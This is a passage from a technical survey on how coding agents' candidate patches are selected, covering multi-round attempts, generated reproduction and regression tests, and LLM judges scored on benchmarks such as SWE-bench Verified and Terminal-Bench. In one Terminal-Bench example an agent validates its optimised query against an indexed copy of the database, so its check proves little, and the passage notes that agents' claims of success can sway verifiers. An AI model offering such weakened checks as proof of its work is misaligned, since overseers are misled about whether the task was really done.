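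New attempts did better when they saw summaries of several earlier attempts instead of one. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 69.9% in the first round. In the second round, it reached 70.9% when each attempt saw one earlier summary, 75.1% with four random summaries and 78.1% with four selected ones. Second-round attempts were also much shorter. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 41 steps in the first round and 14 in the second.

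The full procedure raised Opus 4.5 from an average of 70.9% to 77.6% on the full benchmark, and from 47.0% to 59.1% on Terminal-Bench. Much of the gain comes from selection. For Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a tournament among the first sixteen attempts raised the resolve rate from 67.4% to 73.6%, and the full procedure reached 75.6%. A fairer test of the summaries would compare the full procedure with a tournament among more independent attempts at the same total cost.

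The second round has a higher average but much less variety:

| Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, 16 attempts per round | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Average solve rate | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Coverage | 85.4% | 81.2% |
| Tasks with all attempts correct | 209 | 350 |
| Tasks with some correct and some wrong | 218 | 56 |
| Tasks with all attempts wrong | 73 | 94 |

The summaries helped Opus solve one task that it had failed sixteen times, but it no longer solved 22 others that it had solved at least once. New attempts succeeded 0.1% of the time when none of the four summaries came from a correct attempt, and 99.2% of the time when all four did. Part of that difference reflects how hard the tasks were, but the comparison of random with selected summaries suggests that summary quality matters too.

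The better round to choose from depends on the verifier. Random choice does better in the second round, while a perfect verifier does better in the first. If a verifier closes the same fraction of the gap between random choice and coverage in both rounds, the first round is better when that fraction exceeds about 55%. The tournament closed only 30% of the gap in the second round. Keeping the patches from both rounds would retain coverage of 85.6%, but the pool would be larger and more mixed. Zeng and colleagues kept the patches from their own rounds because the early ones were more diverse and the later ones more refined.

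### One long session or several short ones

Tasks with a numerical score give the clearest comparison of serial and parallel token use. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents up to 100 million tokens per session on fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up code for graphics processors. They tracked the best solution found at each token budget and converted comparisons between budgets into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds.

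The gain from making more independent attempts can be calculated exactly on this scale, which makes it a benchmark for longer sessions. If one set has n attempts and another has m, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the first set contains it are n to m. Making ten times as many attempts therefore always adds 400 points. Several of the agents initially gained more than this from a longer session, but with the largest budgets all four gained less. Once a longer session gains less, starting new sessions is a better use of tokens than continuing an old one.

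On a packing problem, the crossover for the agent Kimi Code came at 38 million tokens, which suggested splitting a budget of 100 million into about three sessions. The best result from three sessions rated 264 points above one long session and 355 above the best of ten short ones, which correspond to win rates of about 82% and 89% in the fitted model. Liu and colleagues suspect that an agent commits early to an approach that becomes increasingly hard to abandon. The crossover varied between tasks, even within one benchmark, so a developer would need to measure it for each kind of work.

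Agents can also share findings while they work. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put agents into teams of ten with a shared forum and no manager. They gave every agent twelve hours. The best of ten such teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and beat a single team of 100 agents on all four tasks where the researchers tested one. The estimates for teams are rough because each task had only 10 or 11 team runs.

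They explain the result with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln N) for large N. Teamwork raises μ, and running several teams instead of one keeps most of the second term, because that term grows slowly with N. On a graph node classification task, single agents averaged 52 points and teams of ten averaged 79, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69. Extending sessions from six hours to twelve raised an agent's mean score only from 52.0 to 52.7.

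Both studies assume that an automatic scorer can identify the best solution, but ordinary issue fixing has no such scorer. A less reliable final choice reduces the gain from variance. In the normal model, if the selector's estimates have a correlation of only 0.3 with the true scores, the gain from choosing among 100 separate agents on the graph task falls from about 30 points to 9. The benefit of a higher average doesn't depend on the final choice, but for teams it may still depend on the scorer, because they also used it while they worked. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying spreads improvements when the score is reliable, but on a GitHub issue it could just as easily spread a convincing wrong patch to the whole team.

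The results for SWE-Replay and Parallel-Distill-Refine are a better guide to issue fixing, because both systems chose their final patches without the grading tests. Satori-SWE did too, but its improvement depends on a trained reward model. The coverage figures for mixed models assume a perfect verifier.

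## Choosing a patch with generated tests

A system without access to the grading tests can still use reproduction tests to check whether a patch fixes the reported bug and regression tests to check whether it breaks anything else.

### From an issue to a ranking

Agentless generates 40 candidate patches per issue. Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, describe how it chooses among them, and several later systems handle regression tests in much the same way. In outline, a test-based selector works like this:

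1. Run the existing tests on the original code and keep those that pass. A model then removes any that would be a poor check on this fix, for instance because the issue asks for the old behaviour to change.
2. Write reproduction tests from the issue and run them on the original code. Discard any that pass, because they don't show the bug.
3. Run the regression tests on every candidate and keep the patches with the fewest failures.
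4. Run the reproduction tests on the remaining patches and rank them by the number they pass. If no patch passes any, fall back on the regression results.
5. Break ties by majority vote or at random.

Step 2 checks only that a reproduction test fails on the buggy code. The usual standard also requires the test to pass on the developers' fix. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) traces this standard to SWT-Bench, a 2024 benchmark for test writing. Filtering patches through tests that meet both conditions substantially raises the share that are correct, but a deployed system can't check the second condition because it has no developers' fix to run.

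A generated test can fail on the original code for the wrong reason. Suppose a model writes a test for the `kernS` crash in sympy and misspells an import. The test fails on the original code, as a valid test would, but it also fails on every candidate patch, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A test that runs properly but expects the wrong expression does more harm, because only a wrong patch can pass it.

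### R2E-Gym's scoring rule

Jain and colleagues combined the two kinds of test into a single score. A patch that passes fewer regression tests than the best candidate scores zero. Any other patch scores one point for each generated test it passes. Here is an invented example:

| Patch | Regression tests passed (of 40) | Generated tests passed (of 10) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 6 | 6 |
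| B | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 39 | 10 | 0 |

The system submits B. It rejects C because of one failed regression test, even though C passes every generated test. Rejecting C makes sense if it broke something, but not if the failing test is unreliable or checks behaviour that the patch was meant to change.

The generated tests come from a separate testing agent, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 2,203 test-writing trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It has the same tools as the coding agent, so it can read the repository's existing tests and run its own drafts. Each run produces a script of ten tests meant to cover different inputs and corner cases. Jain and colleagues sampled seven scripts per issue, or about 70 tests.

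These tests were used to choose among 26 patches for each SWE-bench Verified task. A single attempt resolved 34.4% of tasks, and coverage, the share of tasks with at least one correct patch, was 64.4%. Test-based selection levelled off at 43.7%, which closes about 31% of the gap between those two figures.

### Ties and toxic tests

The plateau occurs mainly because most generated tests don't separate correct patches from wrong ones. Jain and colleagues call a test distinguishing if at least one patch in one of these groups passes it and none in the other group does. On most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests were distinguishing.

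This definition is strict, since a test that rejects nineteen wrong patches but accepts a twentieth doesn't count as distinguishing. But a single wrong patch that passes every test ties with the correct ones, and the test score then gives no reason to prefer either. The chance of such a tie grows with the number of candidates. Many of the tests had more basic faults. Some passed on the original code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Others failed even on the developers' fix, mostly because of errors in the tests themselves.

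Jain and colleagues call a test toxic if some wrong patch passes it but no correct patch does. Toxic tests count as distinguishing under the definition above, so the share of useful tests is even lower than 20%. Toxic tests are rare overall, but they made up as much as 10% of the tests on a small group of problems. With 70 tests, that would give a wrong patch a lead of up to seven points. R2E-Gym and CodeMonkeys both add a model's judgement to the test results, partly to break ties.

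### Testing the tests on 82,579 patches

The R2E-Gym results date from April 2025, and models now write better tests. To measure the improvement, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had current coding agents write test suites for 619 tasks in *SWEPATCHTEST* and ran each suite on a large pool of patches. The tasks cover ten programming languages and come from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, a newer set of long engineering tasks. The 82,579 patches come from real attempts by more than twenty models. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had an average of about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones per task.

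A suite accepts a patch only if every test passes. The benchmark has four main measures:

- **Gold Recognition Rate** is the share of tasks on which the suite fails on the buggy code and passes on the reference patch, the fix supplied with the benchmark.
- **Wrong Patch Detection Rate** is the share of wrong patches that the suite rejects, averaged over tasks.
- **Correct Patch Acceptance Rate** is the share of correct patches that it accepts, also averaged over tasks. This is the true-accept rate.
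- **Joint Validation Rate** is the share of tasks on which the suite recognises the reference patch, rejects every wrong patch and accepts every correct one.

A run that ends without a usable verdict, for instance because it times out, counts as neither an acceptance nor a rejection.

The first three columns of figures below are the paper's results. The last two apply the earlier success formula to a task on which 40% of attempts succeed, counting every wrong patch that a suite didn't reject as a false acceptance.

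| Model writing the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | All verdicts right | Success with four attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.57% | 50.20% | 9.21% | 53% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.74% | 62.19% | 7.92% | 59% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% | 7.11% | 63% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% | 5.49% | 61% | 66% |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected more wrong patches than any other model's, but they also rejected half of the correct ones. They accepted the reference patch on 59.29% of tasks and classified every patch correctly on 57 of the 619 tasks. GPT-5.6-sol's lead over Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in the number of tasks with every patch classified correctly was not statistically significant.

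The Joint Validation Rate is stricter than a selector needs, because it requires correct verdicts on more than a hundred patches when a system might have only ten to choose from. The rate would fall further if the pool were larger. The acceptance rates matter more for selection, and they rank the models differently. With four attempts, GPT-5.6-sol's strict tests are a disadvantage because they often reject every correct patch. Opus 4.8's more lenient tests do better with few attempts, but the best result they can reach with more attempts is lower.

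These forecasts are probably too optimistic for an accept-or-reject system. The formula treats verdicts on different patches as independent, but the system uses the same test suite for every patch for a task. If that suite contains one unreasonable assertion, every correct patch may be rejected, and further attempts won't help. Ranking patches by the number of tests they pass, as R2E-Gym does, is less sensitive to this problem, because an assertion that no patch satisfies lowers every patch's score by one point and leaves the order unchanged.

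The tasks are also harder than usual, because Lu and colleagues dropped bugs that a panel of test-writing agents consistently reproduced. They also dropped tasks with weak official tests, which makes the labels more reliable. Results on the remaining tasks varied widely by benchmark. On SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected 82.57% of wrong patches and accepted 79.19% of correct ones. On DeepSWE, they rejected 96.82% but accepted only 34.26%.

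### How a convincing test goes wrong

One task concerns Caddy, a web server whose `default_bind` configuration option sets the network addresses it listens on. A user reported that the server would not start if this option listed several addresses, because the configuration parser failed on the second one. The fix had to accept several addresses as the global default while still letting individual sites override it.

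GPT-5.6-sol wrote a test that failed on the buggy code and passed on the reference patch, which is the usual standard for a reproduction test. But the test ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, and it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. It also required an error when `default_bind` was empty, which the official tests don't require, so it rejected a patch labelled correct.

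Across all the patches for this task, the test rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones. If 40% of the patches were correct, an accepted patch would have about a 49% chance of being correct, so the test would help little.

The issue doesn't specify address order or how to handle an empty option, so the model had to guess what the maintainers wanted, and a different guess would not necessarily have been a mistake. Some disagreements with the official tests therefore reflect gaps in the issue or in the tests themselves. Others are avoidable. For example, a bug in the Redis database let a script pass a large number in scientific notation to a command that accepts only plain integers. One correct patch changes how the scripting code formats numbers, and another changes a condition in a number-conversion library. A test that runs the script and checks the stored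 value would accept both, but a test that looks for a call to a particular helper function could reject one.

*TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found similar weaknesses with a smaller pool of ten implementations per task, five correct and five wrong. Tests written by Claude Fable 5.1, the best model in the comparison, succeeded on 59.67% of 300 tasks when checked against the reference solution alone, but on 28.00% when they had to classify all ten implementations correctly. The researchers analysed 286 failures by the best configuration from each of six model families. Half came from faulty checks, 34.6% from behaviour that the tests did not cover and 15.4% from errors in running the tests.

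### Investigating the bug before writing the test

A model that writes a test from the issue text alone has to guess how the code behaves. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReProAgent*, instead had an agent investigate the repository first. It finds the code likely to be at fault, traces how the bug arises, and plans the setup and assertions before it writes the test and runs it. If the test passes on the buggy code, the agent revises it. If the test fails, the agent reviews three things:

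- whether the test covers the behaviour described in the issue,
- whether it failed because of its own logic and not, for instance, because of a missing dependency, and
- whether the result matches the failure that the user reported.

In one example, Django's message system turned an empty string into Python's null value, `None`, when it saved and reloaded a message. The agent traced this to a line that checked `if obj.extra_tags`, which is false for an empty string or a missing value. Its test saved and reloaded a message with an empty string and checked that the string was still there. Two earlier test-writing systems had failed to write a valid test for this issue.

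With GPT-5-mini, ReProAgent wrote tests that failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix for 70.30% of the issues in SWT-Bench Verified, at an average cost of $0.14 per issue. OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, reached 62.4% with the same model. On SWT-Bench Lite, the figures were 58.43% for ReProAgent and 38.0% for OpenHands.

Most of this success seems to come from running and revising the test. Zhang and colleagues removed one stage at a time from a version that used Qwen3-Coder and had a 60.05% success rate on the Verified issues. Removing the stage that finds the faulty code lowered the rate to 55.89%, and removing either of the other two preparatory stages lowered it slightly less. Without feedback and review, the rate fell to 22.86%. They removed feedback and review together, so their separate contributions are unclear.

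Better tests modestly improved patch selection. When Zhang and colleagues added ReProAgent's tests to the filtering stage of Agentless, the number of resolved SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 188 to 201 out of 500. The paper also reports a larger gain, from 194 to 226, but in that setup the model could revise a failing patch up to five times instead of choosing among finished ones, so some of the gain may come from the extra tries.

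Jain and colleagues also found that exploring the repository helped. They replaced their testing agent's tests with those published for Agentless, which a model had written without exploring the repository. In a system that also used a trained verifier, this lowered the resolve rate from 51.0% to 48.8%.

### Picking the relevant regression tests

A model doesn't have to write regression tests, but there are usually too many of them. Chen and colleagues counted an average of 11,769 per SWE-bench Verified task. Across their experiments, running a full suite took nearly 24 minutes on average. At that rate, testing 40 candidates one after another would take about 16 hours. Most of the tests are unrelated to the issue, and an unreliable test can lower a correct patch's ranking.

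TestPrune selects about nine tests per issue, which take 52 seconds to run. A model first lists the functions most likely to contain the bug and the ten test files most likely to exercise them. The system then runs those files and records which lines of the suspicious functions each test executes. It picks the test that covers the most lines, then the one that covers the most of the remaining lines, and so on until no remaining test covers a new line. If several tests tie, it keeps up to three, and a model chooses when there are more.

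About 63% of the selected tests ran the function that contained the bug, compared with 28% of the roughly 80 tests that Agentless used. Chen and colleagues then gave Agentless different tests for choosing among the same patches. The table shows how many of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks Agentless resolved with patches from each of two models. Otter, a separate system for writing reproduction tests, supplied six tests per issue.

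| Regression tests | Reproduction tests | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Agentless | 254 | 194 |
| TestPrune | Agentless | 260 | 202 |
| TestPrune | Otter | 268 | 204 |
| TestPrune | Agentless and Otter | 278 | 219 |

Changing only the regression tests resolved six or eight more tasks. The paper's headline improvement of 9.4% to 12.9% is relative, and it also depends on the extra reproduction tests, which account for most of the gain. TestPrune contributed to one of the six reproduction tests, because Otter used TestPrune's selected tests as examples for it. The experiment did not combine Otter's tests with Agentless's original regression tests, so it can't fully separate the two effects.

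Using several reproduction tests protects against a bad one. On one Django issue, Agentless had failed to reproduce the bug, but one of Otter's tests did, and the system then selected a correct patch. The new tests also caused some losses. With Claude, the full combination resolved 30 tasks that the original system had missed, but failed on six that the original had resolved. Many of the losses came from ties, in which a majority vote favoured a common wrong patch. In others, a misleading reproduction test caused the wrong patch to be ranked first.

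TestPrune's regression tests can also help an agent while it is still writing a patch. When Chen and colleagues gave Trae Agent these tests as a tool, it resolved 351 tasks instead of 325 with one attempt per task. But it also failed 17 tasks that it had resolved without them, mainly because the tests missed the bug and the agent stopped looking once they passed.

### Searching for inputs on which candidates disagree

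Reproduction tests written before the candidates exist can't target the differences between them. A test can separate two patches only if it uses an input on which they behave differently, so adding tests on other inputs doesn't help. Researchers have tried targeting such differences mainly in competitive programming, where each candidate is a complete program that reads an input and prints an output.

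S\* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) first runs all the candidates on model-written inputs and groups those that give the same outputs. It then compares the groups in pairs. For each pair, a model reads one program from each group and writes inputs that should make them behave differently. S\* runs both programs on these inputs, and the model chooses the better one after reading the outputs. The final answer comes from the group that wins the most comparisons.

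An ordinary generated test needs both an input and the correct output, and working out the output can be as hard as solving the problem. To compare two candidates, the model only has to find an input on which their outputs differ and recognise which output is better. Li and colleagues compared the methods on LiveCodeBench problems, choosing among eight candidates from each of four models. All the methods first filtered the candidates with each problem's public example tests.

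| Selection method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Public tests only | 53.8% |
| Generated tests with predicted outputs | 55.3% |
| LLM judge without new test results | 55.7% |
| Inputs written to separate the candidates | 57.5% |

These averages are calculated from the paper's results for the four models. Li and colleagues report an average of 53.1% for generated tests, which does not match their individual figures, and conclude from it that generated tests were no better than public tests alone. The new method scored highest for every model, but the differences are only a few points and they ran each experiment once.

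In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to find inputs on which two candidate programs give different outputs. The agent receives a problem and the two programs, runs them as often as it needs to, and then writes a small program that generates an input. In reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 if the outputs differed, 0 if they matched and −1 if the input broke the problem's rules.

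Ma and colleagues' system then chooses a program by vote, so it doesn't need to know the correct outputs. For each input, it groups the candidates that print the same output and gives one vote to every candidate in the largest group. The candidate with the most votes over all inputs wins. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, voting with 16 inputs from the official tests selected better programs from 64 candidates than voting with 64 random inputs. The trained agent's inputs did even better than the official ones there, but slightly worse on two other benchmarks. Ma and colleagues report gains of up to 10 to 15 points over other methods that run the candidates.

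The vote works if correct programs outnumber any group of wrong programs that make the same mistake. This may not be true on a hard problem, and a better input could then make the wrong group win more clearly. Having a model judge the outputs avoids this problem, but the model can misjudge them.

GitHub issues are harder to handle this way because an input may be a whole configuration or a series of calls, and two correct patches may differ in details such as error messages. *TestPrism* (Li, Hu and colleagues) tests a related method on a benchmark that includes repository tasks. Several agents each write a test and a repair, and the system runs every agent's test on the other agents' repairs. If a repair fails a test, either the test is too strict or the repair is incomplete, so a reviewer that hasn't seen the repairs checks the test against the task description. If different repairs pass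 all the approved tests, the system searches for inputs that separate them. This method raised the share of tasks with entirely correct verdicts by 8.67 to 9.00 percentage points over the agents' usual setup. The experiment measured the quality of the tests, so the effect on choosing patches is unknown.

### Training on tests that discriminate

A model can also learn to write tests that better distinguish correct patches from wrong ones. The usual approach is to collect examples of test writing and fine-tune the model on those whose tests fail on the buggy code and pass on the reference patch. Lu and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning on the examples whose tests were best at accepting correct patches and rejecting wrong ones.

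The experiments started from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on records of issue fixing. Each selection rule was used to pick 2 billion tokens of test-writing examples from the same pool to add to the training data. Another version doubled the amount of data chosen for discrimination, partly by drawing on a larger pool.

| Added training data | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | All verdicts right | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt |
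|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.75% | 25.28% | 1.29% | 67.53% |
| Tests chosen on the reference patch | 59.00% | 43.98% | 2.26% | 69.47% |
| Tests chosen for discrimination | 64.37% | 50.27% | 3.23% | 70.24% |
| Twice as much of the latter | 72.14% | 51.62% | 3.88% | 71.84% |

Any training on test writing made a large difference. Choosing training examples for discrimination improved both acceptance and rejection by a further five or six points, which merely making the tests stricter or more lenient could not do. The final model's verdicts were entirely correct on only 24 of 619 tasks, up from 8 for the original model.

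The same training made the model better at fixing issues, but the better selection rule had an advantage of only 0.77 points on SWE-bench Verified. Lu and colleagues did not use the improved tests to choose among several patches. The training data must include both correct and wrong patches for each issue, which makes it harder to collect than examples checked against a single fix.

### More tests or more patches

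The simplest remedy is to run the testing agent more often. Jain and colleagues compared this with generating more patches, again in their system that also used a trained verifier. Going from 16 to 21 patches raised the resolve rate from 47.6% to 48.4%, while keeping 16 patches and adding five test-writing runs raised it to 49.3%. The difference is only four or five tasks out of 500, but the test-writing runs were also usually much cheaper than generating more patches.

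When coverage is well above the resolve rate, as it was here, many unresolved tasks already have a correct patch among the candidates, so another set of tests may be more useful than another patch. The Agentless results support this, since adding Otter's reproduction tests to Agentless's own resolved 17 or 18 more tasks without any new patches.

The extra tests need to differ from the existing ones. Ten tests in one script may share the same misunderstanding of the issue, but the model might interpret the issue differently in a separate run. Separate runs help less when the issue leaves out something that the official tests check. For example, a dozen runs on the Caddy issue could all produce tests that ignore the order of the addresses, because nothing in the issue suggests that it matters.

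## Choosing a patch with an LLM judge

An LLM judge can also read the candidate patches and choose one without running any code, so it needs no working test environment. It may notice a difference between two patches that pass the same tests. But it can choose a wrong patch that looks convincing, and it may misread the issue in the same way as the model that wrote the patch.

### What to show the judge and what to ask

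The simplest judge scores each patch on its own, which takes one call per candidate. A judge can also read two candidates side by side, which draws attention to their differences but takes more calls. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li et al., 2026) compared these options on SWE-bench Lite, where the base model resolved 23.5% of tasks. Scoring candidates one at a time raised this to 29.7%. An earlier pairwise method reached 31.0% with three times as many calls, and the paper's own pairwise method reached 33.0% with twice as many.

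The evidence conflicts on whether a judge should compare more than two attempts at once. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) found that, for language-model agents in general, judging the whole list at once worked best. But Kim and colleagues found that, on coding tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, a series of choices between two attempts worked better than choices among four, eight or sixteen.

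Another decision is how much of each attempt to show the judge. The patch is short, and it is all that the grading tests examine. The full trajectory also shows which commands the agent ran and what they returned, but it mixes this evidence with the agent's claims of success. Jain and colleagues found that an agent's reasoning can sway a verifier, so *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* kept trajectories away from its judges. The agent's final message alone may do little harm. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) randomly varied whether judges saw this message along with the patch, and detected no effect on how often they accepted wrong patches.

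As a compromise, the judge can read a summary of the trajectory. Kim and colleagues found that summaries led to better choices than full trajectories with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The advantage was clearest in the last round of their tournament, where the remaining attempts were hardest to tell apart.

An LLM judge can give each patch a yes-or-no verdict, a numeric score or a set of marks against a checklist. Yes-or-no verdicts leave many candidates tied, and scores on a coarse scale can too.

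### Using the whole score distribution

When Kwok and colleagues had an ordinary judge score pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts, it gave both attempts the same score 27% of the time. Some of these ties hide a preference. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score, and an ordinary judge keeps only the likeliest one. In this invented example, the judge would give both attempts a 5:

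| | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Likeliest score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | 15% | 40% | 45% | 5 | 4.30 |
| Attempt B | 5% | 35% | 60% | 5 | 4.55 |

The expected score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, and it separates the two attempts. LLM-as-a-Verifier builds on this idea without any special training:

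1. The prompt contains the task, two trajectories and one criterion. It asks for a score for each trajectory on a scale with 20 levels. The levels are letters, which makes it possible to read a probability for each one.
2. The system reads those probabilities at the point where the model writes each score, and calculates the expected score.
3. It repeats the evaluation, by default eight times, and averages the results.
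4. It does the same for three separate criteria: whether the trajectory meets every requirement, whether the final output has the expected format, and whether the logs and tool outputs are free of signs of failure. It then averages the three scores.
5. It rescales the averages to lie between 0 and 1 and converts the difference d between the two into a preference, 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Because d can't exceed 1, the preference always lies between 27% and 73%. A clear win counts for more than a narrow one, but no single comparison can determine the outcome.

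Kwok and colleagues measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a correct Terminal-Bench attempt higher than a wrong attempt at the same task. Finer scores raised this accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%, and using sixteen evaluations instead of one raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%. These gains overlap, so they can't be added up. Sixteen evaluations also cut the ordinary judge's ties to 5.5%, but only made it as accurate as a single evaluation with expected scores.

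One Terminal-Bench task asks for a faster version of a slow database query that returns the same output. A correct attempt waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. A wrong attempt stopped waiting and ran the original query on a copy of the database with added indexes, so its comparison proved little. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified this flaw but described it mildly. Over 100 evaluations on a five-point scale, the ordinary judge preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, so with random tie-breaking it would have been right about 56 times. Expected scores favored the correct attempt 69 times on the same scale and 77 times on the 20-level scale. However, expected scores on the 20-level scale also favored the wrong attempt 23 times, which the ordinary judge never did.

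Some providers don't reveal their models' token probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis of both trajectories and passed it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities they could read. With one evaluation, this method was 80.1% accurate, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. After sixteen evaluations, the advantage shrank to about two percentage points because averaging broke many of the ties in GPT-5.5's scores.

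### A tournament with a few pivots

Comparing every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 comparisons. Kwok and colleagues reduce this by comparing most candidates only with a few strong ones, called pivots. With three pivots, the procedure is:

1. Arrange the candidates in a random ring and compare each with the next one (20 comparisons).
2. Make the three candidates with the highest average preference the pivots.
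3. Compare each of the other 17 candidates with each pivot (51 comparisons), and the pivots with one another (3 comparisons).
4. Submit the candidate with the highest average preference over all its comparisons.

That makes at most 74 comparisons. The system skips pairs it already compared in the ring, so the actual number is between 68 and 70.

Using pivots instead of comparing all pairs loses little accuracy. In a test with 20 attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Selecting among the attempts raised this to 65.8% with one pivot, 66.2% with three, 67.1% with nine and 67.4% with all pairs compared. One pivot gave almost 90% of the gain from comparing all pairs, with about a fifth of the comparisons.

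With three criteria and eight repeats, each comparison takes 24 evaluations of two trajectories, so a tournament with 20 candidates and three pivots needs nearly 1,700 evaluations. To reduce that number, a developer could try fewer repeats before trying fewer pivots, since each additional repeat improves accuracy less than the one before.

### Position bias

Judges can favour a candidate because of its place in the prompt. Suppose that patch X should score 0.65 and patch Y 0.70, but the judge adds 0.10 to whichever comes first. If X comes first, it wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Repeating the comparison in the same order gives the same wrong result. Averaging the scores over both orders gives X 0.70 and Y 0.75, so Y wins.

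*LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) applies this remedy to the two leading candidates, comparing them in both orders on every criterion. The ring in LLM-as-a-Verifier balances the order without extra comparisons, because every candidate is shown first once and shown second once. The later comparisons with pivots don't guarantee this balance. If a judge only names a winner, a system that takes eight votes on a pair can collect four in each order without adding votes.

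To find out whether position bias matters, a developer can run the judge on a sample of pairs from the pilot in both orders and count how often the winner changes. Some changes will be random, so it helps to run a few pairs twice in the same order for comparison.

### What LLM-as-a-Verifier adds

On SWE-bench Verified, Kwok and colleagues took one attempt from each of three models: Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The attempts resolved 76.1% of tasks on average. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among them raised this to 78.2%, a quarter of the way to the 84.4% that perfect selection would have reached. The gain over using only Opus 4.5, the best of the three at 76.8%, was 1.4 points, or seven tasks. On Terminal-Bench, with five attempts per task by GPT-5.5, selection raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1%, so the judge, an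 older model than GPT-5.5, closed 38% of the gap.

Results also depend on the judge. Tomihari and Ichikawa applied LLM-as-a-Verifier to five candidate programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, using the same model to write and judge them. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 87.6% with Gemma 4 31B, but only from 78.1% to 78.6% with Qwen3-32B.

Their own method also uses the judge's criticisms to generate new candidates. If every candidate scores poorly or too many criteria remain unresolved, the model repairs the two leading programs and writes one from scratch. It discards any new program that fails the public tests, then chooses among the rest and the original winner. This can solve a problem that every original candidate got wrong. The extra step added another 1.3 points on LiveCodeBench with Gemma and 1.0 with Qwen. Across eight benchmarks and both models, it beat selection alone in nine of sixteen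 cases.

### Knockout rounds over summaries

Kim and colleagues used Recursive Tournament Voting to select attempts before and after their second round. The method compares summaries of the sixteen attempts in pairs. The model that wrote the summaries votes eight times on each pair, and the winner advances until one attempt remains. This takes 15 pairings and 120 votes, and each vote requires reading only two summaries. More votes per pair improved the result, but the gains began to level off at around eight.

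The knockout is useful even without a second round of attempts. It raised Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified by 6.2 points, which was 39% of the gain that perfect selection among the sixteen attempts would have given. On Terminal-Bench, it raised Sonnet's score from 40.6% to 54.6%, which was 53% of the possible gain.

The table shows how often the model chose the correct attempt when only one of the two was correct. Choosing at random would be right half the time.

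| Model and benchmark | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 69.1% | 68.3% | 60.6% | 55.6% | 67.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.6% | 66.2% | 53.3% | 55.6% | 66.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 81.4% | 78.9% | 67.9% | 64.3% | 77.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 80.5% | 87.0% | 78.6% | 62.5% | 81.7% |

Accuracy tends to fall in later rounds because the wrong attempts that survive are the most convincing. Kim and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench is easier to judge because command output often shows directly whether an attempt worked, whereas a SWE-bench judge has to predict the result of hidden tests from a summary of a code change.

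A knockout usually fails when only one attempt is correct, because that attempt must win four comparisons in a row. At Opus's rates on SWE-bench Verified, the chance of this is about 16%, compared with 6% for choosing at random. A pivot tournament doesn't eliminate a candidate after a single loss.

A model that generates good patches may still judge them poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average solve rate of the five models on SWE-bench Verified, but when it compared a correct and an incorrect attempt from its second round, it picked the correct one only 48.3% of the time. The final knockout added less than half a point. Kim and colleagues suggest using a separate judge or training the model to compare attempts.

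### Grading against a checklist

To decide whether a patch is correct, a judge has to work out what a correct patch would do and check the candidate against it. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* separates these two steps. An agent first explores the repository and writes a checklist, or rubric, for the issue. A judge then marks each candidate against every item, without running code.

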